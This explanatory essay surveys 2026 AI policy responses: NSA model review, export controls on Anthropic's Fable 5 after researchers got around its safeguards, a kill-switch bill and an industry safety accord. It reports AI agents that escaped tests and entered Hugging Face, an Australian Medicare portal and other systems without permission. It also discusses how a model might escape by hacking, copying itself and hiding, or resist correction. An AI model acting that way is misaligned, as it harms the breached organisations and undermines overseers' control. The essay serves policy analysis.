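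The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use a classified test to decide which AI systems are "covered frontier models". The NSA is an intelligence agency that also defends government computer systems. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence.

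The classified test measures only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that deceived its makers but was bad at hacking would fall outside the order. The choice of agencies also narrowed the order's focus. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes reports that officials wanted the traditional security agencies to lead rather than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. Days after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

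By 24 June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review, and the White House was urging Meta to join them (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). By then the companies had good reason to doubt that the review was really voluntary.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company gave only to trusted partners, but adds safeguards that block dangerous requests. That Friday, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationalities, so it shut both models off for everyone.

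The reason was apparently a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Froman reports two other theories in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without permission, and the other is that the administration was continuing the Pentagon's quarrel.

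On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

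On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". Officials approved a wider release about two weeks later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review became voluntary "in name only" once companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. For 18 days, Anthropic had needed an export licence to let a foreigner use its model. The letter withdrawing the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, states that "a license is no longer required".

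### Whether the export controls made sense

The case for the controls starts from Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk, points out that a version with easily bypassed safeguards might be nearly as dangerous. Governments regularly step in when other products pose foreseeable risks of this size. The Center also saw a useful precedent, because a government that can block a model over hacking risks could also stop companies from handing all their AI research over to AI.

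Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique had not given access to the dangerous abilities, only to some probably harmless requests that the filters block to be safe. When the company tried the same task on other models, including much weaker ones, all of them could write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. If Anthropic was right, the officials were justified in acting quickly on a Friday night after an alarming report, but had much less reason to keep the controls for another 18 days.

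Anthropic's other objection was that no company can make its safeguards impossible to get around, so the same standard would "essentially halt" all new frontier models. This is a strong complaint about unequal treatment, but somebody who shares Russell's view of licensing could accept the premise and conclude that the evidence calls for a halt. Anthropic still accepted some government control, saying that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process.

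Many outside critics also focused on the process. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that without a proper law the government could regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, conceded that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but worried that a president with secret rules could hold back one company's model to help a rival, or give one political party early access. Neither abuse had happened, but there was some reason for suspicion. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic by labelling it a supply-chain risk. That ruling concerned a different measure, and the government's request to OpenAI suggests that officials were motivated by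 more than a grudge against one company.

A ban on one model also causes only a short delay. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, Schneier expected rival companies to catch up within months and freely available models to do so within a year. He thought a delay would be useful if countries used it to agree on what to do, but they have no means of doing so. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments should use the time to repair software and make important systems harder to attack. The administration had instead proposed cutting $700 million from its civilian cybersecurity agency. The essay accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind.

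Foreign governments had a different reason to worry, because the US government had shown that it could cut their citizens off from the best AI in an evening. Froman expected some countries to turn to weaker models, largely from China, that nobody could take away. That would make an international agreement on AI harder to reach, because more of the technology would be beyond American control.

### Agents that broke into real systems

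In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. These were better warning shots than the Amazon report because AI agents had actually taken unauthorised actions.

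The main federal measure that followed was a voluntary testing framework, which the White House finished in early August. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that this came weeks after the breaches, but Trump's June order had demanded the framework within 60 days, so the deadline would have fallen then anyway. Officials kept the framework secret, and on 10 September CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that they had still not published it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Representative Lori Trahan argued for a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned".

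Trahan had just co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would create such civilian oversight. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act would instead make the NSA's review compulsory and penalise companies that refused it.

The AI Kill Switch Act was the most direct response to the break-ins. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their models and cut off dangerous users. A company that did either would have to tell the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. A company that disobeyed an emergency order from the department could be fined up to $20 million a day. California's legislature had passed a similar shutdown requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. As with the drug laws, politicians responded to an alarming event by taking up an idea that others had already worked out.

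A kill switch would have helped with the 2026 incidents, since the companies could still turn their agents off. It is less useful against the machine in Russell's argument, which has a reason to disable the switch. The bill would still make companies maintain a shutdown ability that they might otherwise neglect. None of these three bills had become law by early December.

Enthusiasm for the original plans was already fading by 14 August, when the government cut back a new clearinghouse for software flaws. It was meant to be a broad coordination system but became a way of sorting reports. On 1 and 2 September, the United States persuaded all the G20 countries to endorse the non-binding Carolina Principles, which discourage new AI rules where existing laws are enough. American officials had taken much the same position in Delhi, so their view of international rules had changed little after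 six months of incidents.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November his government was planning tougher rules but had not yet passed any.

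The three-month silence may have angered officials more than the breach. AI has no equivalent of the early-warning treaty that followed Chernobyl. A company can report an incident to California or the EU, and the country where it occurred may still not find out until much later.

Australia also has little power over a model that OpenAI is training in the United States, and even a much worse breach would not have changed that.

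### From a resignation to the White House accord

The September debate over slowing down, which followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, also reached the White House. The political reaction to his resignation is hard to separate from the reaction to the break-ins and to Amodei's call for a slower pace. The resignation mattered, even though it harmed nobody and didn't test any safeguard, because people inside the companies were now publicly making an accusation that officials had been able to dismiss when it came from campaigners.

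On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which will make it harder to tell whether official documents mean a chatbot or a machine more capable than people.

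The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should then receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

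The accord is closer to Russell's concern than the June order, because it covers alignment and begins before a model is finished. On paper, it resembles part of what Amodei had asked for. But it creates no legal duties, sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, and leaves companies to hire their own auditors. It does mention that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests he saw little need for a law.

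### An inquiry and two larger proposals

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer. CBS News said in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was reportedly seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Companies must answer such demands, but the inquiry doesn't create new rules. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which works better against a company that has exaggerated its safeguards than against one that openly builds something dangerous.

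The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and any two members can introduce one. Nair, writing for the news site Forkast, therefore gives it too much weight in describing a sharp divergence in American policy within 48 hours, from the Carolina Principles to a proposed ban. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the bill would apply to systems already in use. It also reports that Casar now gives priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

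British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). His "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham intends to pursue it when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order could delay the law, because an agreement among rivals may take years.

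The table pairs the main events of 2026 with the responses to them. Several responses had more than one cause, so the pairings are approximate.

| Date | Trigger | Harm done | Response | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability | None known | US order of 2 June on reviewing models | No, companies volunteer |
| 12 June | Amazon researchers get around Fable 5's safeguards | None known | US export controls | Yes, until 30 June |
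| Summer | OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Unauthorised access to a company's systems | AI Kill Switch Act | No, a bill |
| June, disclosed in September | OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | Minor, according to the prime minister | Planned Australian rules | Not yet |
| September | Coxon's resignation, after months of break-ins | None from the resignation | White House accord, 29 September | No, a voluntary promise |
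| September | Fear of superintelligence | None | Sanders and Casar's ban | No, a bill |
| Summer and autumn | Safety incidents at AI companies | Several breaches | FTC inquiry | Its demands do, but it makes no new rules |
| 30 November | Fear that AI will soon improve itself | None | Manchester Compact | No, a proposal |

### Hacking or loss of control?

The June directive is the best evidence against the company head's belief that governments won't act until there is a disaster. Within three days of a model's release, and with no known victims, a government that disliked regulation made one of the world's leading AI companies switch off its best product. OpenAI then delayed its own release because officials asked.

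But the directive had little to do with loss of control. It restricted who could use the model, and the government withdrew the directive after the company blocked a particular way of misusing the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did say that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Researchers use the word differently, since a model could serve American interests in every test and still have aims of its own.

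American officials also reacted more forcefully to the Amazon report, which involved no known harm, than to the later break-ins. This was partly because the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports, while no agency had comparable power over a company whose AI agents misbehave. An expert quoted by SecureWorld called voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress. He was talking about forcing companies to submit models. Ten days later, officials put heavy pressure on a company through export controls, which did not require that power.

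A model's hacking ability is also easier to measure. A tester can count the flaws it finds, but there is no accepted test for whether it would resist correction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that one proposed federal framework relied on measures of loss of control that do not yet exist. Cyberattacks also worry officials who have never thought about superintelligence. In August Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks were the most immediate danger from frontier models.

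The two dangers overlap. A model trying to escape would probably have to break into other computers, copy itself and hide, so testing its hacking ability also tests whether it could get away. If the NSA found that a model could do this, its developer would have a good reason to guard it more carefully, but the test would not show whether the model was likely to try. The June order also concerns release, but a company can run a dangerous model on its own computers for months beforehand and may use it to build the next one.

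The laws that deal most explicitly with loss of control predate all of these incidents. California makes companies plan for a model that evades control, and the EU's code of practice has them assess the same risk. Legislators had years to listen to people who worried about it, while officials responding to Mythos had weeks and gave the problem to agencies that already dealt with hackers and foreign spies. This fits the concern that an emergency produces rules against whatever has just gone wrong.

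Stronger rules may still come, since Congress took nearly two years to act after Bhopal and the Hugging Face intrusion was only last summer. But people died at Bhopal, and a defender of the company head could argue that without deaths the pressure will fade, as it seemed to when officials cut back the clearinghouse. As of December 2026, no law in the United States stops a company from training a more capable model if the company can't show that people could control it. Burnham's compact would at least make human control the subject of an international agreement, but he needs support from the same G20 countries that endorsed the Carolina Principles in September.
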